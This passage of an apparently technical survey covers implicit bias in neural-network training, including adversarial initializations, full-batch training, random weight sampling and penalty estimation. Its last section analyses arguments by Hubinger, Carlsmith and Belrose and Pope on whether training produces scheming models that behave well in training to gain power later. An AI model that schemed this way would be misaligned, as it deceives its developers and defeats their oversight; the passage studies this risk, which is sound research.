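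The central flow describes the path of training and restricts the endpoint without determining it. The flow stops at any solution with zero loss and sharpness below 2/η. In the running example with η = 0.15, these include solutions with w₁ anywhere from just above 0.67 to just below 2.44. We have to follow the flow from the start to find out which one training reaches. Jacobs and colleagues' potentials for sign descent also describe only the path.

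The step size alone can't select the solution. For the loss (xy − 1)², the sharpness at a zero-loss point is 2(x² + y²), which reaches its minimum of 4 at (1, 1) and (−1, −1). Only a step size of exactly 1/2 permits these two points and no other zero-loss points. *Implicit regularization of normalized gradient descent* reports that, in simulations with this step size, the weights moved around the two points in complicated patterns without converging.

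### A definition of an implicit regularizer

*Normalized gradient descent* divides the gradient by its length, so step k has a preset length a_k. Unlike ordinary steps, these steps don't shrink as the gradient vanishes near a zero-loss point, so the weights keep crossing the zero-loss set, and each crossing can move them a little along it.

For this algorithm, the same paper replaces the informal idea of implicit regularization with conditions that one can check. Let f be the loss and g another function, both with minimum 0. Then g acts as an *implicit regularizer* under these conditions:

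- f + g grows without limit in every direction.
- Near any zero-loss point where g is positive, every sufficiently short step of length a lowers g by at least ω·a^p, for some fixed ω > 0 and p ≥ 1.
- The sum of a_k^p over all steps is infinite.

If the steps are short enough and training starts close enough to the zero-loss set, the weights end up near the minimizers of f + g. If the step lengths also shrink to zero, the weights converge to those minimizers. The theorem covers a broad class of losses, including ones with kinks like those of ReLU networks.

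For the loss (xy − 1)², the regularizer is g = (x² − y²)². Gradient flow conserves x² − y², but discrete steps shrink it. An ordinary step of size η multiplies x² − y² by 1 − 4η²(xy − 1)², a similar shrinkage to that in the diagonal network, and a normalized step of length a multiplies it by 1 − a²/(x² + y²). The shrinkage stops under ordinary gradient descent when the error vanishes, but continues under normalized descent, which drives x² − y² to zero if the sum of a_k² is infinite, as it is for step lengths proportional to 1/√k. Starting from (2, 0.5), where the sharpness is 8.5, normalized descent with a constant step length of 0.1 halves x² − y² in about 230 steps. If the step lengths then shrink slowly enough, almost every run converges to (1, 1) or (−1, −1), the two flattest solutions.

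This is an objective for the endpoint, and in the example it does not depend on the data, because replacing the target 1 with another positive number leaves g unchanged. Finding g is difficult. For a smooth loss, g must never increase along gradient flow, so conserved quantities are natural candidates. The paper shows how to build them from the symmetries of a model. Its tabulated examples have two or three variables.

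The diagonal network shows that conserved quantities may not be enough. Its products u_i·v_i are conserved, so the obvious candidate for g is the sum of their squares. In the running example, g is zero at some parameters for each of (0, 1), (2, 0) and (−8, 5), and also for zero-loss solutions arbitrarily far away. So f + g does not grow in every direction, and the theorem doesn't apply. Even if training drove g to zero, that would not determine which weights w it reaches.

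## Whether the training path matters in deep networks

For diagonal networks, researchers can calculate how the starting weights, the step size and the gradient noise move the endpoint. They have no such formulas for ordinary deep networks, so they change or remove one part of the training procedure and compare the test accuracy of networks that all fit the training set. If test accuracy changes a lot, the architecture and the data alone can't explain why the usual networks do well. The training path explains little if randomly drawn weights that fit the training set do just as well. The experiments described here began in 2019 and use image classifiers that are small by current standards.

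### Starting from weights that fit random labels

Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, built starting weights from which SGD reaches poor solutions. Their recipe does not use the true labels:

1. Copy each training image several times, blank out a random share of the pixels in each copy, and give every copy a random label.
2. Train the network from an ordinary random start until it fits all of these labels.
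3. Use the resulting weights as the start for training on the original images with the true labels.

They tried this "adversarial" start with four convolutional architectures on four datasets of up to about 123,000 training images and ran each setup with five random seeds. The table gives average test accuracies for ResNet18, an 18-layer network, on CIFAR-10. In every row, the networks fitted at least 99.99% of the training images.

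| Training on the true labels | Random start | Adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With a penalty on the squared weights | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With data augmentation (random crops and flips) | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

The two plain SGD runs share the architecture, data, loss and optimizer, so the 29-point gap must come from the starting weights. On CIFAR-100, the gap reached about 40 points. If training minimized a penalty that doesn't depend on the starting weights, both solutions would minimize it, and the penalty couldn't explain why one does better on new images.

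Plain SGD traveled 0.95 times the length of the final weights from a random start, but only 0.21 times from the adversarial one. This resembles linear regression, where training ends at the zero-loss solution nearest to the start. With all three additions, the ratio from the adversarial start was 12.4, but much of that distance is shrinkage, because a ratio that large is possible only if the starting weights were more than 11 times as long as the final ones. By similar arithmetic, the adversarial starting weights were at least twice as long as the random ones, so part of their effect may come from their scale.

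*Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) used the same method to produce weights with zero training loss and 48% test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay at these weights, but SGD with label noise moved away from them and came within 1% of the accuracy that ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

The experiment proves that the architecture does not guarantee a good solution. It gives little evidence about how much ordinary runs depend on their initialization, because nobody uses an adversarial initialization in practice. It also shows that common additions to SGD can remove the dependence on initialization. Two of them, the weight penalty and data augmentation, change the objective, so runs that use them no longer test implicit bias alone.

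### Training without gradient noise

Many researchers believed that SGD found good solutions because of the noise from small batches. Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* by training a ResNet-18 on all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images at every step. They started from a recipe tuned for SGD and changed it in stages.

| Training | Updates | Accuracy on held-out images |
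|---|---|---|
| SGD with 128 images per step | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, similar settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Full batch, longer, with a gentler learning-rate schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| The same, with a cap on the length of the gradient | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| The same, with a gradient penalty and larger steps | 3,000 | 95.68% |

The gradient penalty, which is added to the loss, is the average squared length of the loss gradients on fixed blocks of 32 images that together make up the training set. Earlier theory had derived this term as an approximation of the effect of small batches. Adding the penalty to ordinary SGD changed its accuracy by only 0.1 points, as one would expect if SGD already has a similar effect implicitly.

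The random crops and flips still added randomness, so Geiping and colleagues also replaced them with ten fixed variants of each image. Full-batch training then reached 95.11%, compared with 95.20% for SGD on the same enlarged set. The modified recipe also worked for three larger networks without changes to the settings, and for a fourth after they adjusted the cap.

Gradient noise is therefore unnecessary for high accuracy on this task. The path may still matter, because the full-batch runs follow gradients from an ordinary start and needed several changes to match SGD. The 20-point gap in the table doesn't prove that it matters, because after 300 updates the unmodified full-batch network fit even the training data poorly and so was not a competing zero-loss solution.

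The gradient penalty also can't distinguish between solutions with zero loss on every example, because every block's gradient, and therefore the penalty, is zero at all of them. It can influence the outcome only before training reaches such a solution, or when something else, such as weight decay, keeps the loss above zero.

### Drawing the weights at random

In 2022 Chiang and co-authors proposed the *volume hypothesis*, which holds that, among the weights that fit the training set, those that do well on new data take up far more volume than those that do badly. If so, any method that fits the data would probably find a good solution. They tested this without using gradients at all, by drawing weights at random and keeping the networks that happened to fit, a procedure they called Guess and Check. Mingard and co-authors had argued in 2021 that SGD behaves much like such sampling, under strong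 assumptions such as infinite width.

The computation Guess and Check needs grows exponentially with the size of the training set. Random labels match 16 two-class examples with probability one in 65,536, and 32 examples with probability about one in 4.3 billion. Peleg and Hein (2024) therefore used only two classes and at most 32 training images in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*. Their main comparison used 2,000 small convolutional networks from each method, all of which fit the same 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7.

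When they drew the starting weights uniformly between −1 and 1, as Chiang and co-authors had, SGD reached an average test accuracy of 83.6% and Guess and Check 82.8%. With a standard initialization, whose weights are smaller, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and Check's accuracy hardly changed, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network doesn't change its predictions. With the larger weights, the network trained by SGD had large outputs, so the loss and its gradient became tiny as soon as it fitted the data, and training effectively stopped early.

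A function that fitted the 16 images and guessed on all others would score 50%. Random networks score about 83%, so the architecture already favors functions that suit these images. SGD with a proper initialization adds another 13 points. When SGD started from networks that Guess and Check had found, it improved nearly all of them, and they ended up about as good as networks trained from the usual initialization.

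Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the networks. Wider networks did better under SGD but not under Guess and Check, and the probability that random weights fit the data did not change with width. They concluded that the benefit of width comes from SGD. Deeper networks did worse under Guess and Check and either worse or no better under SGD, so Peleg and Hein attributed the effect of depth to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts when there is more data.

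Chiang and co-authors reported that random networks also improve with width when compared at similar training loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that fits the data lowers its loss without changing its predictions, so this comparison requires dividing the output by some measure of the network's scale. They used the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. When Peleg and Hein instead used an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. To avoid depending on this choice, Peleg and Hein based their conclusions on test accuracy alone.

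*Neural Redshift* (2024) also reinterprets the experiment by Chiang and co-authors. It replicated their result with squared error in place of their loss, but not with an architecture designed to lack the usual bias. The paper therefore attributes the result to how the weights determine the function, since random weights in standard networks mostly produce simple functions.

A theoretical argument explains why random sampling can do well. If a random draw computes the true function with probability p, Guess and Check stops after at most about 1/p draws on average, so it in effect chooses from a list of about 1/p functions. The number of examples needed to choose well from a finite list grows only with the logarithm of its length. With p = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, about 700 examples are enough for an error of 10%, although finding a fit could take 10³⁰ draws.

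According to *Deep lifts* (2026), Buzaglo and co-authors proved in 2024 that randomly sampled networks that fit the training data do well on new examples if the labels contain no errors and a network of the same kind could have produced them. Harel and co-authors extended the analysis to two-class problems with noisy labels, but only for networks with binary weights. Applying these theorems to SGD would require a separate argument that it resembles random sampling.

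### Counting the networks that fit

In 2026, Yang and co-authors reported much better results for random solutions on larger training sets. They used methods from molecular simulation to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination of training loss and test performance. In many of their models, most low-loss settings did at least as well on new data as heavily tuned SGD, although in one case this advantage disappeared for wide enough networks.

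Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the size of the training set explained the disagreement with Peleg and Hein. They studied networks whose weights are all +1 or −1, with 76,000 to 152,000 weights, on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small images of clothing). The training sets had 30, 300 or 600 images from ten classes. To count settings far too rare for Guess and Check, they used the Wang-Landau algorithm:

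1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, and compute the new training and test accuracy.
2. Accept the change with a probability that is lower if the current estimate says that many settings share the new pair of accuracies.
3. Raise the estimated count for the pair where the walk now stands, which discourages later visits.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, repeat with smaller adjustments until the estimates settle.

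The longest run took 645 hours. The table shows the results for the smallest network on MNIST. The second column gives the most common test accuracy among all settings that fit every training image.

| Training images | Random settings that fit | Full-batch gradient training | Mini-batch gradient training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

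Full-batch training's lead over random settings shrank from 30.2 points to 13.5. The lead was smaller at 600 images than at 30 for every network on both datasets, although it didn't always shrink from 300 to 600. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer's bias dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data grow.

Their data can be read differently. With 600 images, gradient training was still 5 to 14 points more accurate in every comparison. The gap in points shrinks partly because all the accuracies rise. For the network in the table, with 30 images, random settings made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. The ratio also rose for the other two networks on MNIST but fell for all three on Fashion-MNIST. Any prediction that random settings would catch up on the full 60,000 MNIST images is an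 extrapolation.

Every weight in a binary network has size 1, so all settings of a given network's weights have the same Euclidean norm and the same ℓ1 norm. These norms therefore can't explain why gradient training finds binary networks that are better than typical ones. Pakman and colleagues caution that binary networks differ from ordinary ones with continuous weights.

### Runs that differ only in the random seed

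For standard image classifiers, test accuracy varies little between runs with different random starts. Liu and colleagues trained ResNet18 with plain SGD from a random start, using five seeds, and got a test accuracy of 84.8%, with a reported spread of ±0.2 points. If the path mattered a great deal in ordinary training, we would expect such runs to end at solutions of different quality.

Differences are larger in less common conditions. The five runs with the adversarial start and only a weight penalty all fitted 100% of the training images, but their test accuracy was 83.2% with a spread of ±3.7 points. From random starts, the same procedure had a spread of ±0.06 points. Pakman and colleagues report a spread of ±8.0 points for mini-batch training of their smallest network on 300 MNIST images and ±0.8 for full-batch training, although some of these runs may have fitted the training images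 less well than others.

Equal test accuracy is weak evidence that two runs found the same function. Two networks with 95.3% accuracy each misclassify 4.7% of the images, so they can disagree on up to 9.4% of them. The test images also come from the same source as the training set, so accuracy on them doesn't measure how the networks treat unfamiliar inputs, where the training data constrain them least. The small spread in accuracy therefore shows that ordinary starting points lead to solutions of similar quality, but not how similar the solutions are.

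### Estimating a penalty from the leftover gradient

Comparisons of test accuracy can show that a training procedure has a bias, but they don't reveal which penalty, if any, would describe it. Rudoler and colleagues try to measure the penalty directly. As described earlier, they search a chosen family for the penalty R whose gradient best cancels the gradient of the loss L. They score the fit by

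1 − ‖∇L + ∇R‖²/‖∇L‖²,

with both gradients taken at the final weights. The score is 1 if the penalty cancels the gradient of the loss exactly and 0 if it does no better than having no penalty.

They first checked the method on ReLU networks they had trained with known mixtures of ℓ1 and squared Euclidean penalties. It accurately recovered penalties of intermediate strength. Very weak penalties left too little signal, and very strong ones pushed most weights so close to zero that the method couldn't distinguish the two penalties, because their smoothed ℓ1 norm is quadratic there.

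Early stopping in linear regression is a test case with a known answer. Ali and co-authors proved that gradient descent from zero, stopped at step t, gives exactly the solution of a regression with a quadratic penalty. The penalty's matrix depends on the inputs, the step size and t. In the example with input (1, 2), output 2 and step size 0.1, the penalty is an ordinary ridge penalty with λ = 5 after one step, 1.67 after two and 0.71 after three. It approaches zero as training converges.

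Rudoler and colleagues simulated a regression with 1,000 examples and 10 weights. The penalty matrix has 55 free entries, but one training run gives only 10 equations, one per weight. They therefore trained on several datasets with the same inputs and different outputs, always stopping at step 500, and recovered the full matrix from ten runs. They could fit only a diagonal matrix from a single run. It differed from the true matrix, but training with it as an explicit penalty and without early stopping gave the same weights as the early-stopped run.

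Dropout was harder to describe. In linear models, it acts like a squared Euclidean penalty whose strength depends on the data. A penalty of this kind was fitted to each of 480 networks trained on MNIST with eight dropout rates, two depths, three widths and ten seeds, but it explained only a small part of the leftover gradient.

They then took the ten networks with three hidden layers of 256 units and a dropout rate of 0.3, returned to the same starting weights, and retrained without dropout.

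| Training | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Dropout | 98.345% |
| No dropout, no penalty | 97.86% |
| No dropout, fitted penalty | 97.85% |

The fitted penalty had no visible effect, and the retrained network did worse than the dropout network with all ten seeds. The two networks disagreed on about 1.7% of the test images, roughly three times the difference in their accuracy, although both classified every training image correctly.

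The estimated coefficients were only about one billionth because these networks fit the training set so well that almost no gradient was left. For the same reason, the method can't detect a bias among zero-loss solutions. All 480 estimates were positive, including those for the 60 networks trained without dropout. The estimates for those 60 can't reflect dropout, and Rudoler and colleagues note that they may reflect incomplete training.

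### Why a good fit does not prove that a penalty exists

Even a perfect score shows only that two gradients cancel at one point. The point need not be a minimum of the penalized loss, and if it is one, retraining may find another. Rudoler and colleagues prove that retraining recovers the original weights if the penalized loss is strongly convex, or if it is convex and curves upward in every direction at those weights. Without convexity, they prove only a local version, which requires retraining to end near the original weights.

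Successful retraining doesn't identify the penalty either, because any penalty with the same gradient at that point passes the first test equally well. A flexible enough family of penalties always contains one that passes. For example, if every weight w_i has its own coefficient λ_i in the penalty ½Σλ_i w_i², setting λ_i = −(∂L/∂w_i)/w_i, where L is the loss, gives a perfect score for any training procedure, provided that no weight is zero.

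Suppose that gradient descent on the example above starts at (1, 0) and stops after one step at (1.1, 0.2), where the gradient of the loss is (−0.5, −1). A ridge penalty with a single coefficient scores at most 0.36. A ridge penalty with separate coefficients of about 0.45 and 5 scores 1, and minimizing the penalized loss gives exactly (1.1, 0.2), so this penalty passes both tests. So does a penalty of 5/2 times the squared distance from (1, 0).

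The two penalties predict different results for other data. If the output changes from 2 to 4, one step of training leads to (1.3, 0.6). The squared distance from the start predicts this point exactly, while the penalty with separate coefficients predicts (2.2, 0.4).

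## Arguments about scheming that assume a fixed preference for simplicity

Two AI models can behave identically throughout training and differently afterwards, just as two penalties can account for the same training run and predict different results for other data. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses the word *scheming* for a model that performs well in training as part of a plan to gain power later, for itself or for other AI systems. A scheming model and a model with the goal its developers intended may give the same answers on every training example, and would then have the same loss. Some researchers therefore estimate the likelihood of scheming from the *inductive bias* of training, meaning all the factors besides the data that influence which solution training reaches.

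*How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) illustrates the problem with colored shapes. In the training images, one shape is always blue and another is always red. The test images swap the colors. A classifier that uses color and one that uses shape fit the training images equally well but disagree on every test image. According to Hubinger, training always produces the one that uses color.

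Hubinger analyzed two cases. With *low path dependence*, similar training runs converge to essentially the same solution, whatever happens early on. With *high path dependence*, they can produce very different models, depending on the order in which each model acquires its parts. Hubinger leaned slightly toward low path dependence, considered both plausible, and concluded that training produces scheming by default in either case. Carlsmith estimated a probability of about 25% that scheming would arise in a somewhat better-than-human model that pursues goals coherently and understands that it is in training, if developers use standard methods on varied, long tasks.

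### The simplicity argument

For low path dependence, Hubinger argues as follows.

1. The training tasks are so hard and varied that only models that fully understand what their developers want perform well.
2. Such a model has three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for finding actions that achieve a goal, and the goal itself. All the models that perform well need about the same knowledge and procedure, so they differ in complexity mainly through their goals.
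3. A model with the intended goal has to store a description of it, or at least an exact pointer to the relevant knowledge. A scheming model can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, because it can work out while running that good behavior in training serves that goal.
4. Training selects the model with the simplest description. If the intended goal is complicated enough, that model is a schemer.

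Steps 1 to 3 are assumptions about what capable models contain. Step 4 is a claim about implicit bias, and it needs a ranking of models by simplicity that stays the same for all data and training paths.

The ranking of models by simplicity also has to be precise. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shared knowledge and procedure take a billion bits to describe, the intended goal takes 1,000 bits, and the simplest long-term goal takes 100. If training follows a *simplicity prior*, which gives a model with a description of K bits a weight of 2^(−K), the schemer, which has the long-term goal, is 2⁹⁰⁰ times as likely. But the two total lengths differ by less than one part in a million. If training only came within 0.1% of the shortest description, it could end a million bits above the minimum, and the 900-bit difference would not help us predict the outcome.

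It is unknown how much simpler a schemer's goals would be than a non-schemer's. Hubinger suggests that a bias of 10 bits toward scheming might be easy to overcome, while 10,000 bits might require fundamentally different training methods. Carlsmith expects the difference to be small, because schemers and non-schemers both need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward. A schemer's goal would then be simpler only in how it points to one of these concepts.

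The word "simple" also has several meanings in this debate. Carlsmith distinguishes the length of a network's algorithm when rewritten as ordinary code from the number of parameters the network uses to carry it out. The first measure depends on the programming language. Switching languages changes every length by at most a constant, but Carlsmith doubts that we can always ignore the constant. In the example above, a translator between two languages could easily take more than 900 bits. In a third sense, a hypothesis is simple if it has a high prior probability. "Training prefers simple models" is then true by definition, so it predicts nothing.

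Simplicity might also matter without any implicit bias. A simpler goal may take up fewer parameters and leave more for other work, which would raise the model's reward in training. Carlsmith finds this the most compelling reason to think that simplicity matters. The argument doesn't require any ranking of models beyond the training objective, but it does require parameters to be scarce. It also gives no reason to favor one of several models that already perform equally well, which is the case Hubinger considers.

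Hubinger weighs simplicity against speed. A scheming model has to do extra reasoning to conclude that good behavior now serves its goal later, so a strong enough preference for fast computation would count against scheming. Hubinger doubts that such a preference is compatible with good performance, citing *double descent*, in which error on new data can peak when a network is just large enough to fit the training set and then fall as the network grows further. In that case, the smallest network that fits the data is the worst one to choose. This evidence may also count against a strong preference for algorithms that use few parameters, although the size of a network is different from the share of it that an algorithm uses.

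Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of a schemer's extra reasoning outweighs the advantage of its simpler goal. This guess compares two biases, one toward simpler goals and one against extra reasoning, whose sizes nobody has measured for models of this kind.

### The counting argument

The counting argument compares numbers of goals instead of their lengths. In Carlsmith's version, it has four steps:

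1. To perform well without scheming, a model needs a fairly specific goal. If training rewards gold coins collected during an episode (roughly, the period over which training rewards the model's actions), the model has to value those coins, something that closely tracks them, or the reward itself.
2. A scheming model can have almost any goal that extends beyond the episode, such as making paperclips or staples forever.
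3. So there are more schemers than non-schemers among the models that perform well.
4. Other things being equal, training should select a schemer.

Step 4 requires weighting the models. In what Carlsmith calls the strict version, every model that performs well is equally likely, which is as strong an assumption about training as a simplicity prior. Carlsmith doubts this assumption because the types of model differ in ways that may affect training. Similarly, if Bob prefers Mexican food, he may eat at the only Mexican restaurant in an area with ten Chinese ones.

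A large numerical advantage for schemer-like goals can also be easy to overcome. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ schemer-like goals for every other goal. If each step of gradient descent can halve the set of remaining goals, 100 steps are enough to cancel that advantage, and a very large training run may have more than a million steps. However, the steps help only if something in training favors the non-schemer. If both models have the same loss, the implicit bias has to favor the non-schemer, for example through a preference for less computation.

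Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy" version. The argument is that models could become schemers in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial probability unless there is a strong reason why training would avoid it. This version relies on our ignorance about the bias and requires no ranking. But it doesn't specify the probability, and Carlsmith calls it unprincipled and informal.

If goals are weighted by a simplicity prior instead of equally, the counting argument and the simplicity argument become the same calculation. For example, 1,024 goals of 110 bits each have a combined weight of 2¹⁰ · 2^(−110) = 2^(−100), the same as a single goal of 100 bits. A class with more members takes fewer bits to specify, so Hubinger uses the count as a first estimate of simplicity.

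### When the path matters

For high path dependence, Hubinger replaces the comparison of finished models with a story about the order of changes.

1. Early in training, a model acquires proxies, which are rough substitutes for the intended goal. In a video game where the coin is always at the right edge of the screen, for instance, an agent learned to move right instead of seeking the coin.
2. Refining the proxies brings diminishing returns, so the model learns a great deal about the world, including the training process, before its proxies are exact.
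3. The model then knows more about what its developers want than its goals reflect. Any change that connects its behavior to this knowledge improves its performance.
4. One such change replaces the proxies with a pointer to what the developers want, but making the pointer exact takes many corrections. Turning the proxies into long-term goals is a much shorter change. The model then behaves well because good behavior in training serves those goals.
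5. From then on, the content of the goals no longer affects performance, so gradient descent has almost no reason to change them.

This argument needs gradient descent to tend, at least approximately, to make the changes that improve performance fastest, and it needs specific claims about which changes those are. It doesn't need a fixed ranking of functions. In matrix factorization with tiny initial weights, the tendency is exact, and training adds whichever component lowers the loss fastest. There is no comparable calculation for the proxies and pointers of step 4.

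Carlsmith questions step 4. A model that understands its training could also come to value the reward itself, or something that tracks it closely, and it isn't clear which change is shortest. A long-term goal might also arise earlier for unrelated reasons. Developers could try to remove it with adversarial training (training on examples that expose the wrong goal) before the model understands its situation. But they might not think of every wrong goal or know when that understanding begins.

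Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define path dependence as the sensitivity of a model's behavior to the details of training. They break it down into properties that may vary separately, including how much runs with different random seeds differ and how well the final model can be predicted from a half-trained one. Another property, closely related to penalties, is whether a *closed form inductive bias* exists, meaning a rule for judging by inspection which of two solutions training is more likely to reach, such as counting the connections in each. The alternative is a rule for what training builds in its first tenth, another for the next tenth given what already exists, and so on.

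A closed form, in this sense, is a penalty function that we can minimize without running the training. The ℓ1 norm is one for diagonal networks that start near zero, while Greedy Low-Rank Learning is a step-by-step rule. The simplicity argument requires a closed form, unlike the path argument. Hebbar and Hubinger were mostly agnostic about which description fits real training. If path dependence is high, they expect checks on partially trained models to be more reliable, but designing a training procedure that follows a chosen prior to be almost impossible.

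Getting the same result from every random seed doesn't show that the implicit bias has a closed form. Vardi and Shamir's single ReLU neuron, started at zero, ends at the same weights in every run, but those weights depend on when one example stops contributing to the gradient. Carlsmith similarly distinguishes whether reruns differ from whether it matters that training has to build a model in a certain order. Evolution also works in small steps, and may have been unlikely to produce wheels for this reason. Carlsmith guesses that the order matters and that scheming is more likely if it does, because a model could come upon a scheming goal early and keep it.

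### The overfitting parallel

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a counting argument that has a false conclusion. A network that generalizes has to compute fairly specific outputs on new inputs, whereas a network that overfits can compute almost anything there. More networks therefore overfit than generalize, so by this reasoning training should select a network that overfits. In one experiment, a network was trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so almost every function that fits the 992 examples is wrong on nearly all the other problems. The trained network nevertheless generalized to new problems.

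Networks can also represent functions that fit the training data but generalize poorly, as Liu and colleagues showed with adversarial initializations. Belrose and Pope cite another case from Goldstein and co-authors, who added a term to the loss that rewards errors on held-out data. Their networks, trained on a two-class task, fitted the training set almost perfectly but scored below 53% on test data, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5%, although many bad solutions lay close to its path.

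Belrose and Pope blame the *principle of indifference*, the rule that we should give equal probability to every outcome when we know of no reason to favor any. Its results depend on how we divide up the outcomes. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an inscribed equilateral triangle. The answer is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose a random point on a random radius as its midpoint, and 1/4 if we choose the midpoint at random in the disk. A count of goals also depends on how we divide up the possible models.

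Several replies in the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay defend a count that weights each function by how many settings of a network's parameters produce it. Simple functions correspond to more settings, so this count correctly predicts that networks generalize, while counting every function equally doesn't. The overfitting example therefore refutes only the equal count. The replies also point out that the argument about scheming already assumes a model capable of long-term planning. For such a model, every long-term goal is compatible with perfect training performance, whereas not all the functions in the overfitting example are.

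A critic of these replies asked why a weighted count that predicts bad goals doesn't also predict that image classifiers and language assistants will fail. In the game with the coin at the right edge, moving the coin in a few percent of training episodes was enough to make the agent seek it, although many stranger goals also fit those episodes. A defender answered that such agents are far from able to scheme, so they provide little evidence about models that can.

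A similar exchange followed the 2026 post. One commenter argued that if we chose the weights of an enormous network at random, only a tiny fraction of the superintelligent networks would be friendly. The post's author replied that hardly any of the possible genomes for something at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce legs either, yet selection produces legs readily. The author accepts that such counts are some evidence, but weaker evidence the less the method of counting resembles actual training.

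Belrose and Pope also object to the idea that a model contains a separate goal that training could set to almost anything. In their view, a goal is a description we apply to a pattern of behavior, so there are only behaviors to count. This objection also applies to step 2 of the simplicity argument, regardless of the ranking in step 4.

### Do the impossibility theorems refute a preference for simplicity?

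No fixed penalty describes the implicit bias of gradient-based training on a single ReLU neuron, and none describes that of SGD on every convex problem. These theorems exclude only exact minimization of a penalty, so they don't imply that training has no preference for simple solutions. The factor-of-two bound for the same neuron shows that a consistent tendency toward short weight vectors is compatible with the theorem.

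Whether the theorem excludes a simplicity prior depends on what we claim the prior does. One claim is that training ends at the function with the highest prior weight, which means it minimizes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of that weight. Different nonzero weight vectors give the neuron different functions, so the theorem excludes this claim for any ranking of functions that isn't constant away from zero. The theorem doesn't apply to the claim that training from random starts reaches each function with a probability roughly proportional to its prior weight. The evidence on that claim comes from experiments with randomly sampled networks, which usually did worse on new data than networks trained with SGD.

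The theorems do undermine the precision that step 4 of the simplicity argument requires. The neuron's deviation of up to 0.2% in the counterexample is negligible for a norm, but 0.2% of a billion-bit description is two million bits, far more than the 900 bits by which the goals in the example differ. Norms and description lengths are different measures, so this calculation only illustrates that an approximate preference for simplicity might not favor one goal over the other. In the ReLU neuron, the deviation occurred in a weight that the final active examples left undetermined. A scheming model's goal would be similarly undetermined, because by assumption it has no effect on training performance.

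Refuting the claim that training has a fixed preference for simplicity would not make scheming unlikely. Hubinger's argument about the path training takes doesn't assume such a preference, and Carlsmith considers scheming more likely if that path matters.

### Does an observed simplicity bias establish a fixed prior?

There is good evidence for some simplicity bias. Carlsmith cites a finding by Mingard and co-authors that SGD behaves much like random sampling, which tends to give simple functions. Hubinger also cites *grokking*, in which a network trained on arithmetic performs poorly on new problems for a long time and then converges to an exact algorithm. Carlsmith notes that grokking is also compatible with a process in which the order of learning matters.

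These observations show a tendency for particular networks, tasks and training methods, but step 4 needs a ranking that carries over to other networks, tasks and methods. In the diagonal network, training ends at (0, 1) from a very small start and at (2, 0) with label noise. Each endpoint has one nonzero weight, so counting nonzero weights would show the same simplicity bias in both runs. But for the new input (1, 0), the first predicts 0 and the second predicts 2. From a large start, the bias toward sparse weights disappears.

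Experiments also usually measure a different kind of simplicity from the one in Hubinger's argument. They measure the simplicity of a network's outputs, for example by how little they change when the input changes slightly, while Hubinger's argument is about the length of the code for a goal. Belrose and Pope use the tendency toward slowly varying outputs as evidence against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behavior sharply when subtle cues show that it could succeed. So one measure of simplicity favors schemers and the other disfavors them. Norms and effective rank similarly ordered the solutions to Razin and Cohen's matrix problem in opposite ways.

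Researchers were still trying to separate the sources of these biases in 2025, when *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias* (Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) described the inductive biases of neural networks as "poorly understood". If the starting weights contribute to the bias, a ranking that holds for one initialization may not hold for another.

### Reassuring estimates

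Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Their overfitting example undermines the strict counting argument, but it doesn't show whether the actual bias favors or disfavors scheming. Good results on test data don't show this either, because a scheming model would also do well on data that resemble its training set.

Refuting an argument for scheming doesn't justify a probability as low as 0.1%, so Belrose and Pope also need positive evidence that training disfavors schemers. They argue that training prefers outputs that vary slowly, and that modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones, which would have difficulty carrying out the chains of reasoning that scheming requires. Both arguments assume that a tendency of existing networks will persist in much more capable models and be strong enough to determine whether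 training produces a schemer. Hubinger's simplicity argument makes the same assumption about a different tendency. The depth argument is also weaker for a model that can carry out long plans for its users, because such a model has already overcome much of any bias against long chains of reasoning.

Carlsmith's hope that training will favor non-schemers because schemers do extra reasoning has a similar weakness, since it requires a preference for less computation that is strong enough to matter. Wheaton's *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default* bases its estimate on the claim that scheming requires four foundational properties, including goal-directed behavior. Requiring all four lowers the estimate only if some are unlikely given the others, which again depends on what training tends to produce.

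*Counting arguments in AI safety* expresses skepticism toward anyone who claims to predict the motivations of future AI systems with any certainty, in either direction. The estimates from 0.1% to 25% are judgments about a bias that nobody has measured in models able to scheme. An experiment showing how the goals of such models vary with initialization, data and training order would be relevant to all of these estimates.
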